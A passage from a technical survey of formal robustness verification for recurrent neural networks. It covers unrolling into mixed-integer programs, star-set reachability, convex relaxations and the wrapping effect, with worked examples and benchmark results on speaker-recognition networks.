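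A regression network estimates a quantity, such as a battery's charge, and has no label to preserve. The user instead sets a tolerance τ and declares an altered output unsafe if

o′_t ≥ o_t + τ or o′_t ≤ o_t − τ

This gives two half-spaces for each output at each step. In the running example, the second output is originally 2 and can move by at most 0.5, so the network satisfies a tolerance of 0.6 but not one of 0.4. The tolerance need not be symmetric. Overestimating an engine's remaining life is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, so the user may bound only overestimates.

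A single number can summarise a classification requirement. The margin of label l is its lead over the strongest rival:

m(x′) = min over j ≠ l of (o′_l − o′_j)

The network is robust if the smallest margin over all permitted sequences is positive. For the three-label example at step 2, the smallest margin is the smaller of 0.2 and 1 − 8ε. It stays at 0.2 until ε reaches 0.1, falls to 0 at ε = 0.125, and is −1 at ε = 0.25. The margin of 0.2 on the unaltered sequence is A's lead over B, so it does not indicate that C will overtake A as ε grows.

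*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a single-output network as robust if every output value reachable at step T is positive. Any classifier fits this form, because extra ReLU layers can compute the margin from the scores using only subtraction and repeated application of the identity min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a). The margin also allows a more detailed comparison of verifiers than a yes-or-no result does. Lin and Hong report both how tightly their method bounds the margin and how often it proves robustness.

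### Robust, not robust and unknown

For a given input sequence, ε and set of unsafe regions, a network is either robust or not robust, but an attempt to verify it can also return "unknown". Tran and colleagues' algorithm can compute the network's possible outputs exactly, or save time by computing larger sets that enclose them. If the exact outputs overlap an unsafe region, the algorithm returns "not robust". If an enclosing set overlaps one, it returns "unknown", because the overlap may contain only outputs that the network cannot produce.

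Suppose a fast method encloses the second output of the running example in [1.3, 2.7], whereas the true range is [1.5, 2.5].

| Unsafe region | Truth | Verdict from [1.3, 2.7] |
|---|---|---|
| o_2 ≥ 2.8 | robust | robust |
| o_2 ≥ 2.6 | robust | unknown |
| o_2 ≥ 2.4 | not robust | unknown |

An "unknown" verdict can therefore occur whether or not the property holds. Running the network on (0.75, 1.75) would settle the third case, but the second needs a tighter enclosure. A complete verifier can also end without an answer if it runs out of time.

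The verdict is "not robust" whether a few of the permitted sequences fail or nearly all of them do. For the region o_2 ≥ 2.4, the counterexamples are the pairs of first and second inputs that add up to at least 2.4. These pairs form a triangle in one corner of the permitted square and cover only 2 percent of its area, but that is enough for the network to be judged not robust.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore add a proportion to the yes-or-no answer. One of their small networks was not robust when the first of its two input features could rise by up to 0.1 at the third step, and 70.5 percent of the reachable outputs kept the original label. The network was also not robust when both features could fall by up to 0.1 at that step, but 99.3 percent of the outputs kept the label. These proportions measure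 volume in the set of reachable outputs. They match the share of altered inputs that keep the label only if the network stretches every part of the input set equally, so users shouldn't read them directly as failure probabilities.

### What the definition lets through

The reference label is normally the network's own answer, so a network can count as robust even when that answer is wrong. If the correct label in the three-label example were B, the network would give the wrong answer at step 4 for every permitted sequence and still count as robust there. Jacoby and colleagues and Tran and colleagues call the reference the "ground truth" label, although they obtain it by running the network on the unaltered input. If the reference were the correct label instead, the unaltered sequence would be a counterexample whenever the network misclassified it.

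Verifiers can't check correctness in general because nobody has written it down as a formula. Bollig argues that a formal definition of which pictures show a dog would be extremely hard to write, and would probably make an image classifier unnecessary. Verifiers can check robustness because defining it takes only a reference answer and a distance.

A classifier that always gives the same answer with a clear lead is robust at every sequence for every ε, like the tank alarm that never sounds. Conversely, if a classifier is robust at every sequence of length T for some fixed ε, however small, it gives them all the same label. This is because any two such sequences can be linked by a chain of changes of at most ε per step, and the label cannot change at any link. A useful classifier therefore cannot be robust at sequences too close to the boundaries between labels. This is why users verify robustness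 at selected sequences, and why they need the network's accuracy to interpret the results.

### Requirements that connect several steps

Some requirements relate outputs at different steps. Suppose the output of the one-neuron network must not rise by more than 2 from one step to the next. In the running example, the requirement holds because the rise from step 1 to step 2 equals the second input, which is at most 1.75, and the later inputs are negative. The separate output intervals, [0.25, 0.75] and [1.5, 2.5], are not enough to prove this, because they include a rise from 0.25 to 2.5, which is 2.25. No single input sequence produces that rise, since the output is 0.25 at step 1 only if the first input is at its lowest, and 2.5 at step 2 only if that input is at its highest.

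Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for time: "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The formula "φ until ψ" means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. Liang and colleagues use a version that applies these operators to linear inequalities between vectors, which can come from different steps. A complete specification has a precondition on the input sequence, a postcondition on the output sequence and a length. For example, the precondition could be an ε-bounded perturbation and the postcondition could be "always outside the unsafe region".

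For a fixed length, Liang and colleagues prove that every formula translates into a union of polyhedra in the space of whole sequences. Over three steps, "φ until ψ" becomes

ψ_1 or (φ_1 and ψ_2) or (φ_1 and φ_2 and ψ_3)

where the subscript is the step at which the condition must hold. Over a fixed horizon, then, temporal logic is a compact way to write linear constraints that a patient user could write by hand. Regions that constrain one step at a time cannot replace it. The requirement "the output eventually reaches 1", for example, fails only if the output stays below 1 at every step of the same run.

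The compact notation can cause mistakes at the end of a sequence, because this logic treats the vector after the last one as zero. The formula "Always, the next output is at least the current one" therefore also compares the last output with zero, and would fail for any rising sequence that ends above zero. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by stating explicitly which steps to compare.

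Those tests used two networks with random weights, one input feature and sequences of three steps. The first requirement was that a sequence that never decreases should belong to the second class. It failed, with only 17.4 percent of outputs satisfying it. The other was that a sequence should belong to the second class if its first input is no larger than its second, and this held for every such sequence. Both preconditions allow arbitrarily large inputs, so neither is a box around a recorded sequence. The networks are too small and artificial to show how trained ones behave, but the experiment shows that a verifier can decide requirements of this kind.

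Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, apply temporal logic to networks that control agents. Each agent observes its environment, updates its hidden state and acts. The action affects what the agent observes next, so the inputs can't be chosen freely from separate perturbation sets. Uncertainty comes from the initial state and from an environment that can respond to the same action in several ways. The specification's inequalities apply to the state of the environment, such as a vehicle's position, rather than to the network's outputs.

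This setting allows requirements without a deadline, such as an agent eventually reaching its target and staying there. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether any specification that covers a bounded number of steps holds, provided that piecewise-linear constraints describe the agents and the environment. Without such a bound, the problem is undecidable in general.

Counterexamples also change, because a finite run cannot refute "the agent eventually reaches its target" when the agent might still arrive later. Hosseini and colleagues therefore search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier combination of environment state and hidden states without reaching the target. The loop can repeat forever, so a finite description is enough to prove that the agent may never arrive.

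## Exact answers by unrolling and by star sets

An exact verifier decides whether a network can produce an unsafe output, and it does so without enlarging the set of possible outputs. This is possible for ReLU networks over a fixed number of time steps. Once the verifier has chosen one of ReLU's two linear pieces for every neuron at every step, the outputs depend linearly on the inputs, and linear programs can check whether any of them is unsafe. The difficulty is that there are many combinations of choices. A verifier that unrolls the network leaves an optimisation solver to search through them, while one that uses star sets lists the combinations that can occur, one time step after another.

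### One copy of the layer per time step

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) introduced unrolling as a way to verify recurrent networks and built it into a tool called RNSVerify. Unrolling copies the recurrent layer once for each of the T time steps. Copy t receives x_t and the output of copy t − 1, which replaces the stored hidden state, and all copies have the same weights. The resulting feed-forward network reads the whole sequence at once. Akintunde and colleagues prove that it computes the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of length T.

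In a strictly layered network, the input for step 4 must pass through the layers for steps 1 to 3 before the network uses it. RNSVerify offers two ways to carry it. "Input on start" multiplies every input by W_hx in the first layer and carries the products forward. "Input on demand" carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one at its step. The neurons that carry these values must preserve negative numbers, so they cannot simply apply ReLU.

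Akintunde and colleagues compared the two versions on a network with 16 hidden neurons, trained to keep a simulated pendulum upright. The network takes two numbers per step, the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, so input on demand carries two numbers for each waiting step, while input on start carries 16. For eight steps, the optimisation problem had 4,970 variables with input on demand and 11,130 with input on start. Input on demand took about 0.7 seconds, and input on start took between 240 and 693. Input on start would probably be the better choice for a network with 40 input features and only a few hidden neurons, because the products would then be shorter than the inputs.

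In both versions, the problem size grew with the cube of the number of steps. The pendulum network outputs an action at every step, and each action depends on all observations so far, so RNSVerify adds a separate unrolled network for each action. A robustness query about a single recorded sequence needs only one unrolled network.

RNSVerify can also return a counterexample. In one, the pendulum started upright and at rest, and the network pushed it in the same direction three times. This left it 0.046 radians from vertical, just beyond the property's limit of π/70, or about 0.045 radians.

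### Writing ReLU as linear constraints

Let z be a neuron's weighted sum before ReLU and h the value after it. Suppose the verifier knows that z lies between l and u, the neuron's pre-activation interval. If l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0. A neuron is unstable if its interval has values on both sides of zero. For each unstable neuron the verifier introduces a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

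h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, it forces h = z, which is possible only if z ≥ 0. With δ = 0, the third inequality forces h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. This is a version of the big-M method, named after the large constants that switch an inequality off when it should not apply. Here those constants are u and −l, and tighter values give the solver better bounds.

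The one-neuron network again receives the inputs (0.5, 1.5, −1, −3), but each input can now change by up to ε = 1. The pre-activation intervals for the four steps are [−0.5, 1.5], [0.5, 4], [−1.5, 4] and [−4, 2]. The neuron is unstable at steps 1, 3 and 4, so the program needs three binary variables besides the inputs and hidden states. If the user declares o_4 ≥ 1.5 unsafe, the verifier adds that inequality, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. The input sequence (1.5, 2.5, 0, −2) satisfies them and produces the outputs 1.5, 4, 4 and 2, so the network is not robust.

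If the threshold is 2.1 instead, the network is robust, and the solver does not have to try all eight settings of the binary variables because the constraint h_4 ≤ 2δ_4 keeps the fourth output at or below 2. Mixed-integer solvers repeatedly fix some binary variables, bound the values the output can still take, and discard groups of combinations that cannot contain a solution.

For a network with q input features, n hidden ReLU neurons and p output ReLU neurons, a query about the final step of a T-step sequence needs Tq input variables and at most Tn + p binary variables. The program's size grows linearly with T, provided each input enters directly at its own step. The number of on-off combinations can reach 2^(Tn+p), and adding one time step can multiply it by 2^n.

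### How hard the exact problem is

The NP-completeness of ReLU verification reflects this structure. It is hard to find values of the binary variables that produce a violation, but given those values, a computer can confirm the violation quickly by solving a linear program.

The problem remains hard even when the network is narrow and no new noise enters at each step. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer that repeatedly receives its own output as input. It takes no other input after the start, so all the uncertainty lies in the starting state. They proved that deciding whether the network can reach a given region within T repetitions is NP-complete.

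That result measures running time against the length of a problem description that grows in proportion to T. If the description gives T in ordinary digits, a horizon of a million takes only seven characters, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete, so provably no algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the description's length. With no limit on T, the problem is undecidable, as Bollig found for networks that read strings. Bournez and colleagues prove these results by building networks that simulate Turing machines, so the results describe the worst case and do not predict how long verification takes for a trained network.

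Jacoby and colleagues gave RNSVerify a single query about a small trained speaker-recognition network over 180 time steps, and it had not finished after 24 hours.

### Star sets and the operations on them

Tran and colleagues compute the reachable sets directly, using a representation called a star set. A star consists of all points of the form

c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m, where Cα ≤ d and l ≤ α ≤ u

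The centre c and the basis vectors v_1, …, v_m have one coordinate per dimension of the set. The coefficients α_1, …, α_m lie between the bounds l and u and satisfy the linear constraints Cα ≤ d. A star can represent any bounded convex polyhedron. The perturbation set X_t is a star with centre x_t, one basis vector per feature, coefficients between −ε and ε, and no further constraints.

The method needs three operations, and all of them are exact:

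- An affine map, which multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b, changes the centre to Wc + b and each basis vector to Wv_i. The coefficients and their constraints stay the same.
- Intersecting a star with a half-space a·x ≤ g adds one constraint, a·(c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m) ≤ g. The centre and basis vectors stay the same.
- The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For two stars, the verifier adds the centres, puts the two lists of basis vectors side by side and keeps both sets of constraints.

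Earlier exact methods stored polyhedra as lists of inequalities. *NNV* (2020) reports that star sets are much faster because affine maps and half-space intersections are easier to compute with them. Tran and colleagues later extended the verification tool described in that paper to recurrent networks. Star sets also avoid the growth of interval bounds in Xie and Alanwar's rotating two-neuron recurrence, because a star's basis vectors rotate with the hidden state.

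At step t, the verifier takes each star of possible hidden states from step t − 1, multiplies it by W_hh and adds b_h. It then forms the Minkowski sum with W_hx X_t. The result is the exact set of vectors of sums before ReLU that can follow from that star. ReLU itself takes one neuron at a time:

1. If the neuron's sum is never negative in the star, the star stays as it is.
2. If the sum is never positive, the verifier sets that coordinate to 0 with an affine map.
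3. If the sum can have either sign, the verifier cuts the star in two at zero. It keeps the part with positive sums unchanged and sets the coordinate to 0 in the other part.

Finding a sum's exact range requires solving two linear programs, one for each end. Tran and colleagues usually avoid this by first computing a rough range from the coefficients' bounds alone, ignoring the constraints Cα ≤ d. If the rough range lies on one side of zero, so does the exact one, and the neuron does not split the star. *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks* describes a similar filter, which encloses the star in a zonotope, a simpler set whose coefficients have bounds but no other constraints. The filter considerably reduces the number of linear programs.

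### The stars of the running example

In the one-neuron network, α_t is the change to the input at step t and lies between −1 and 1. At step 1, the sum before ReLU is 0.5 + α_1, which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The verifier splits this range into two stars. In star A, α_1 is at least −0.5 and the hidden state is 0.5 + α_1. In star B, α_1 is at most −0.5 and the hidden state is 0.

Adding the second input gives 2 + α_1 + α_2 for star A and 1.5 + α_2 for star B. Neither can be negative, since α_1 is at least −0.5 in star A. Two stars therefore remain after step 2, and both split at step 3.

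| Step t | Sums before ReLU | Stars after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + α_1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 + α_1 + α_2; 1.5 + α_2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 + α_1 + α_2 + α_3; 0.5 + α_2 + α_3 | 4 |
| 4 | −2 + α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + α_4; −2.5 + α_2 + α_3 + α_4; −3 + α_4 (twice) | 6 |

At step 4, the two stars with positive hidden states split again. The other two have a hidden state of 0 and receive a fourth input of at most −2, so their output is 0 and they do not split. The six final stars together give an output range of [0, 2].

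Each of these six stars matches one feasible setting of the three binary variables in the mixed-integer program. The other two of the eight settings are infeasible because they require a positive sum at step 4 after a hidden state of 0 at step 3.

Each of the n hidden neurons can double the number of stars at each step by splitting them, so there are at most 2^n stars after one step and 2^(Tn) after T steps. If the p output neurons also apply ReLU, they can multiply the final number by 2^p, which gives Tran and colleagues' bound of 2^(Tn+p). Splits in the outputs of earlier steps do not add to this exponent because outputs do not feed back into the hidden state. For the one-neuron network, whose output layer has no ReLU, the bound at step 4 is 2^4 = 16, while the actual number is six.

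### What working without unrolling saves

Tran and colleagues describe their method as working without unrolling. This is accurate in that the verifier applies the same layer at each step to the sets from the previous step and never constructs a feed-forward copy of the network. A run to step 20 also gives the exact reachable sets for steps 1 to 19, whereas a mixed-integer program would normally require a new query for each horizon.

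The description of each set still grows with the horizon. Every Minkowski sum adds q coefficients, one for each input feature, so a star at step T has Tq coefficients. ReLU adds no coefficients, but each split adds a constraint. If the perturbation sets are boxes, a star can have up to Tn + p constraints besides the bounds on its coefficients.

Checking one star for unsafe outputs therefore means solving a linear program about as large as the unrolled program with all its binary variables fixed. The star method avoids building the large network and repeating work for different horizons, but its work still depends on T. It also lists every combination that can occur, including those that a mixed-integer solver might rule out in groups. Which approach is faster depends on how many combinations occur and how well the solver can discard them.

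### Every counterexample at once

Exact star sets can describe every counterexample, whereas a mixed-integer solver normally stops at one. They can do this because the coefficients keep their original meaning throughout the calculation. In the running example, α_1 is the change to the first input in every star at every later step. The verifier finds the counterexamples by adding the unsafe region's inequalities to each output star and then applying the resulting coefficient constraints to the inputs.

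For the unsafe region o_4 ≥ 1.5, only the star with output −2 + α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + α_4 can reach it. The counterexamples are therefore exactly the sequences whose changes satisfy

α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + α_4 ≥ 3.5

They occupy one corner of the four-dimensional perturbation set and make up 1/6,144 of its volume. A test of 1,000 random sequences would miss them about 85 percent of the time.

The constraint must apply to all four inputs jointly. Each change on its own can be anything from 0.5 to 1 in some counterexample, but if all four are 0.5, they add up to only 2 and the fourth output is 0. Tran and colleagues therefore return one input set per time step, all sharing the same list of coefficients and the same constraints. Treating these sets as independent would include many harmless sequences.

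### Why the sum needs independent perturbations

The Minkowski sum pairs every hidden state in a star with every input in X_t. The result is exact only if the allowed values of x_t do not depend on the earlier inputs, which is true of the ε-bounded attack. If a sensor adds the same offset to every reading, most of these pairs cannot occur.

In the earlier network with a recurrent weight of −1, for example, a constant offset cancels out of the fourth output. The Minkowski sum gives each step its own coefficient, so it loses this cancellation.

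Star sets could represent the shared offset if the verifier added the offset's basis vector in the hidden state to its basis vector in the new input, instead of placing the two side by side. *NNV* uses shared coefficients in a related setting, where a network controls a machine. The machine's state and the control signal depend on the same coefficients, which preserves the relationship between them. Extending the recurrent method this way would require changing its summation step, but the rest of the procedure could stay the same.

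### The speaker-recognition benchmark

Jacoby and colleagues created the benchmark that several later verifiers use. They trained six recurrent networks on VCTK, a dataset of recorded speech, to tell 20 speakers apart. Each network takes 40 numbers as input at each time step. It has one or two recurrent layers with 2, 4 or 8 memory units each, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons and an output layer with one neuron per speaker. The networks are named by the sizes of their recurrent layers, so N_{4,2} has four memory units in the first and two in the second, and N_{8,0} has one layer of eight.

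They also trained a smaller network with one hidden layer, because RNSVerify's implementation could not handle the others. The queries use the 25 constant random inputs and the limit of 0.01 described earlier, with horizons from 2 to 20. With 19 horizons and 25 inputs, the six larger networks give 2,850 queries.

Tran and colleagues tested their exact method on the smaller network. Even for N_{2,0}, the smallest of the six others, the worst-case bound at step 20 is 2^220 stars, because the 160 neurons in the ordinary layers and the 20 output neurons can split stars too. For these six networks they used relaxed stars, which enclose both halves of a split in one larger set.

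The next table gives the number of exact output stars for some of the 25 inputs (x1 to x25), and the running time at the longest horizon.

| Input | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 15 | T = 20 | Seconds at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 | 377.53 |
| x21 | 2 | 26 | 288 | 3,194 | 161.90 |
| x4 | 2 | 14 | 101 | 784 | 32.74 |
| x10 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 22.43 |
| x8 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0.29 |
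| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

Ten of the 25 inputs, including x2, had a single star at all four horizons. For these ten, no ReLU switched between on and off within the perturbation set, and the exact analysis took at most 0.03 seconds. Since the unperturbed input is the same at every step, the hidden state may settle quickly at values where no neuron's sum is close to zero. Real speech changes continually, so exact analysis may take longer on it than on these inputs.

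For x24, the number of stars grew by a factor of about 1.62 per step, and all four counts are Fibonacci numbers. Fibonacci numbers count the on-off sequences in which "off" never occurs twice in a row, so a neuron that repeatedly splits the stars but cannot stay off for two consecutive steps would produce this pattern. Tran and colleagues do not report which neurons caused the splits. The counts for x10 fit a simpler rule, doubling every second step. Both grow exponentially, but more slowly than the worst-case bound, which at least doubles at every step.

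The running time for x24 rose faster than the number of stars, from 0.05 to 378 seconds. The verifier spent about 0.02 seconds per star at T = 5 and about 0.09 at T = 20, as expected when each star has more coefficients and constraints. If the Fibonacci pattern continued to T = 30, there would be 514,229 stars, and the analysis would take about 13 hours even if the time per star stopped rising. If the running time kept growing at the rate seen between steps 15 and 20, a computer ten times faster could analyze only about four more steps in the same time.

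Running time varies widely between inputs. At T = 20 the mean was about 25 seconds per input, roughly a tenth of the time RNSVerify needed, but five inputs accounted for 99 percent of the total, and the median input had only 12 stars. An engineer therefore cannot estimate the running time of a new query from the size of the network alone.

The number of stars does not indicate how fragile the network is, either. At x8 the network was robust at T = 20 with 14 stars. At x14 it had a counterexample with only one. Nor can the verifier safely skip some of the stars. For x22 at T = 15, just one of 128 reached the unsafe region, but that was enough to make the network not robust. (These counterexamples contradict the verdicts of RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool of Jacoby and colleagues, which reported the network robust at all 25 inputs.)

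### Newer exact methods

The timings for RNSVerify and exact stars date from 2019 and 2023, and exact methods have improved since. Hosseini and colleagues also use a mixed-integer program, but define the hidden state at each step directly from the previous one, so the number of variables grows linearly with the horizon, even when the network controls an environment and acts at every step. Before calling the solver, they compute bounds on every neuron's sum and remove the binary variable for each neuron whose bounds rule out a change of sign.

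They tested this on a network with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons that steers a simulated lunar lander. For the tightest angle limit, RNSVerify took 8,649 seconds to verify five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second time limit at six. The new method took 50 seconds for five steps and 396 for ten. Without the preliminary bounds, ten steps took 1,392 seconds, so the bounds made the solver about 3.5 times faster. Most of the improvement over RNSVerify came from the more compact program. The gain may be smaller for a robustness query about one recorded sequence, where RNSVerify does not need a separate unrolled network for every action.

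*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a new implementation of the star method that succeeds the earlier tool. It includes recurrent networks and lists an exact mode alongside the approximate ones.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid splitting by using hybrid zonotopes, which resemble stars except that some coefficients may only be −1 or 1. Each unstable ReLU adds one such binary coefficient, four ordinary ones and three equations, so a single set replaces a list that could double in length with every unstable neuron. They also use hybrid zonotopes to compute backward from an unsafe region to all the starting states from which the system can reach it.

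Zhang and Xu's main test connected a recurrent model of two carts joined by springs to a recurrent controller, with 12 memory units in total. By step 5, the longest horizon they computed, the exact set had nine binary coefficients, whereas splitting could have produced up to 512 stars. Checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe region still requires a mixed-integer program, and the solver may have to search through all 512 combinations of the coefficients' values. All the uncertainty in this system is in the starting state. An ε-bounded attack would add new coefficients at every step, and Zhang and Xu did not test their method on this case.

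## Faster answers by relaxation and the verdict of unknown

A verifier can avoid listing every combination of active and inactive neurons by computing one simple set that encloses all the outputs. If this set lies outside the unsafe region, the network is robust for those inputs, but an overlap does not disprove robustness because it may contain no real outputs. Tran and colleagues report that, on the small speaker-recognition network, their approximate method returned "unknown" wherever their exact method had found a counterexample.

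A network with two hidden neurons, a_t and b_t, is enough to compare the main methods. It adds up its inputs but keeps the total between 0 and 1:

s_t = a_{t−1} − b_{t−1} + x_t

a_t = ReLU(s_t), b_t = ReLU(s_t − 1), o_t = a_t − b_t

If s_t is negative, both neurons are 0 and so is the output. If s_t is between 0 and 1, the output equals s_t. If s_t is above 1, the two neurons rise together and the output stays at 1. Suppose the original inputs are all 0 and ε = 1, so each input can range from −1 to 1. The true output range is then [0, 1] at every step.

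### Intervals and the wrapping effect

The simplest enclosing set is defined by a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Interval bound propagation carries these bounds through the network. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The method then applies ReLU to both ends of each interval. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

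In the two-neuron network, the first step is exact: a_1 lies in [0, 1] and b_1 is 0. At step 2, s_2 lies in [−1, 2], so a_2 lies in [0, 2] and b_2 in [0, 1]. Subtracting these intervals gives [−1, 2] for o_2. This is too wide because the subtraction treats a_2 and b_2 as independent, although both depend on s_2. For example, a_2 can equal 2 only when s_2 is 2, and then b_2 is 1, so o_2 is 1. The recurrent connections carry the error into later steps, and at step t the output interval is [−(t − 1), t]. By step 20 the upper bound is 20, while the true maximum is still 1.

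Intervals can fail in the same way without any activation function. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes the wrapping effect as the overestimate caused by enclosing a set in a simple shape such as an upright box. When each step starts from the previous step's box, the overestimate can grow exponentially. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through the classic case, a square that rotates without changing size. Turning the box by an angle θ and enclosing it in a new upright box multiplies its width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is about 1.41 for 45 degrees. After eight such turns, the square is back where it started, but a box that was 0.1 wide is now 1.6 wide.

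The linear recurrence of Xie and Alanwar, whose true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero while its boxes grow without bound, shows where the growth comes from:

h_t = U h_{t−1} + v x_t, with −ε ≤ x_t ≤ ε

The rows of U are (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), and v is (0.5, 0.5). Interval arithmetic uses |U|, whose entries are all 0.6. A box with half-width r in both directions therefore becomes one with half-width

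0.6r + 0.6r + 0.5ε = 1.2r + 0.5ε

Starting from zero, this gives the half-width stated earlier, 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1). The smallest axis-aligned box around the reachable states never has half-widths above about 3.03ε and 2.68ε. The results differ because the minus sign in U lets contributions from different steps cancel, and |U| removes that sign.

The long-run growth of a linear recurrence depends on the spectral radius of its matrix, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. The true states stay bounded here because the spectral radius of U is about 0.85, which is below 1. The boxes diverge because the spectral radius of |U| is about 1.2.

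Xie and Alanwar also prove that boxes lose no precision over time in a linear recurrence with known matrices and independent inputs if the matrices have no negative entries, or if they are diagonal, meaning each neuron feeds back only to itself. The recurrent matrix of an ordinary trained network usually satisfies neither condition.

### One triangle in place of two stars

Star sets avoid wrapping, but exact ones multiply as unstable neurons split them. The approximate method of Tran and colleagues instead keeps one star that encloses both halves of each split. Let z be the neuron's sum before ReLU, with pre-activation interval [l, u]. The verifier adds one coefficient y for the neuron's output and three constraints:

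y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the graph of ReLU, and the third joins the ends of the graph. The error is greatest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −ul/(u − l). According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), the triangle is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, so no other convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter.

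At step 2 of the two-neuron network, the triangles give a_2 ≤ (2/3)(s_2 + 1) and b_2 ≥ max(0, s_2 − 1), so the difference a_2 − b_2 is at most 4/3, reached at s_2 = 1. The smallest difference the triangles allow is −1/3, at s_2 = 0. The output therefore lies in [−1/3, 4/3], compared with [−1, 2] from intervals.

Errors still feed back into later steps, but in this network they level off. The upper bounds for the first four steps are 1, 1.33, 1.48 and 1.56, and they never exceed 1.62 however long the sequence is. If outputs of 2 or more are unsafe, the triangle bounds prove robustness for any number of steps, while the interval bounds prove it only for the first. If the threshold is 1.5, the triangle bounds also give "unknown" from step 4 onwards.

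The remaining error comes from relaxing each neuron separately. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, points out that one triangle per neuron is not the tightest convex relaxation of a whole layer, because it drops the dependencies between neurons. Relaxing a_2 and b_2 together would give the exact range here, because their difference stays within [0, 1] for every value of s_2. Salman and colleagues named the limit on triangle-based bounds the "convex relaxation barrier". Solving the linear programs more accurately can't overcome it, so the verifier has to relax several neurons jointly or divide the problem into cases.

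### The relaxation factor

With the triangle relaxation, applying ReLU to one star of input sums produces only one star, so the number of stars no longer grows. A layer of n neurons adds at most n coefficients and 3n constraints. However, each triangle needs bounds l and u, and computing them exactly takes two linear programs per neuron. These programs get larger with every step because the star gains coefficients.

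The faster choice is the rough range that the exact method uses as a filter. This estimate is safe because it always contains the exact interval, but it produces a larger triangle. Tran and colleagues let the user mix the two with a relaxation factor between 0 and 1. Every unstable neuron gets an exact interval at 0, and every neuron gets an estimate at 1. For values in between, the verifier ranks the unstable neurons by the estimated area of their triangles and solves linear programs for those with the largest.

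This description follows the paper's prose, but the pseudocode contradicts it. If N neurons are unstable, the pseudocode solves linear programs for the top RF × N, where RF is the relaxation factor, so a factor of 0 would mean no linear programs. The reported timings fit the prose, since the run at factor 1 was by far the fastest on nearly every query. So does the documentation of NNV, the tool that contains the method, where VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods* lists 0 as precise and 1 as fast. The pseudocode should presumably use (1 − RF) × N.

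The paper's area formula is also wrong. It gives 0.5u(u − l), but the triangle's area is −0.5ul. The formula measures a larger triangle that includes the region below the ReLU graph, and this can change the ranking:

| Pre-activation interval | True area | Area by the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 4] | 2 | 10 |
| [−3, 2] | 3 | 5 |

Neither mistake could produce a false proof, because every interval is valid however the verifier obtained it. Ranking neurons by the wrong area only makes the verifier run some linear programs on neurons where they help less.

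Zhang and Xu keep the number of binary coefficients in their hybrid zonotopes within a fixed limit. They rank the unstable neurons of all layers by a triangle-area score and relax as many as necessary. If the limit is high enough, the result is exact.

At a relaxation factor of 1, the verifier solves no linear programs, even for the final comparison with the unsafe region. Its running time then hardly depends on ε, whereas at lower factors a larger ε slows it by making more neurons unstable. But without linear programs, the triangles' sloping sides have no effect, so the verifier allows each unstable neuron's output to be anything from 0 to u. In the two-neuron network, this gives the same bounds as intervals.

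Tran and colleagues tested the factor on the speaker-recognition benchmark. It had the largest effect on N_{4,4}, which has two recurrent layers of four memory units each. The table gives the number of the 25 inputs at which the method proved robustness, and the verification time in seconds.

| Horizon T | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 (0.07 s) | 25 (0.06 s) | 22 (0.02 s) |
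| 10 | 25 (4.17 s) | 23 (6.58 s) | 14 (0.05 s) |
| 15 | 25 (69.82 s) | 17 (113.62 s) | 13 (0.14 s) |
| 20 | 21 (509.02 s) | 15 (436.16 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |

At 20 steps, avoiding all linear programs makes the method more than a thousand times faster but loses nine of 21 proofs. The middle setting proves less than factor 0 and takes longer at every horizon from 6 to 18 steps, probably because wide estimated intervals make more neurons look unstable. Each such neuron adds a coefficient and three constraints, which makes the remaining linear programs larger.

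Other networks in the benchmark are less sensitive to the factor. For N_{4,0}, which has a single recurrent layer of four units, the method proved 25, 25 and 24 inputs robust at 20 steps with factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and every run took at most 0.13 seconds. Over all 2,850 queries, it proved 2,463 at factor 0 and 1,978 at factor 1. This suggests running factor 1 first, since it takes almost no time, and repeating only the "unknown" queries at factor 0.

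Even at factor 0, four inputs of N_{4,4} at 20 steps remain unproved. Tran and colleagues ran their exact method only on the smaller network, so it is unknown how many of these four are robust.

### Linear bounds traced back to the inputs

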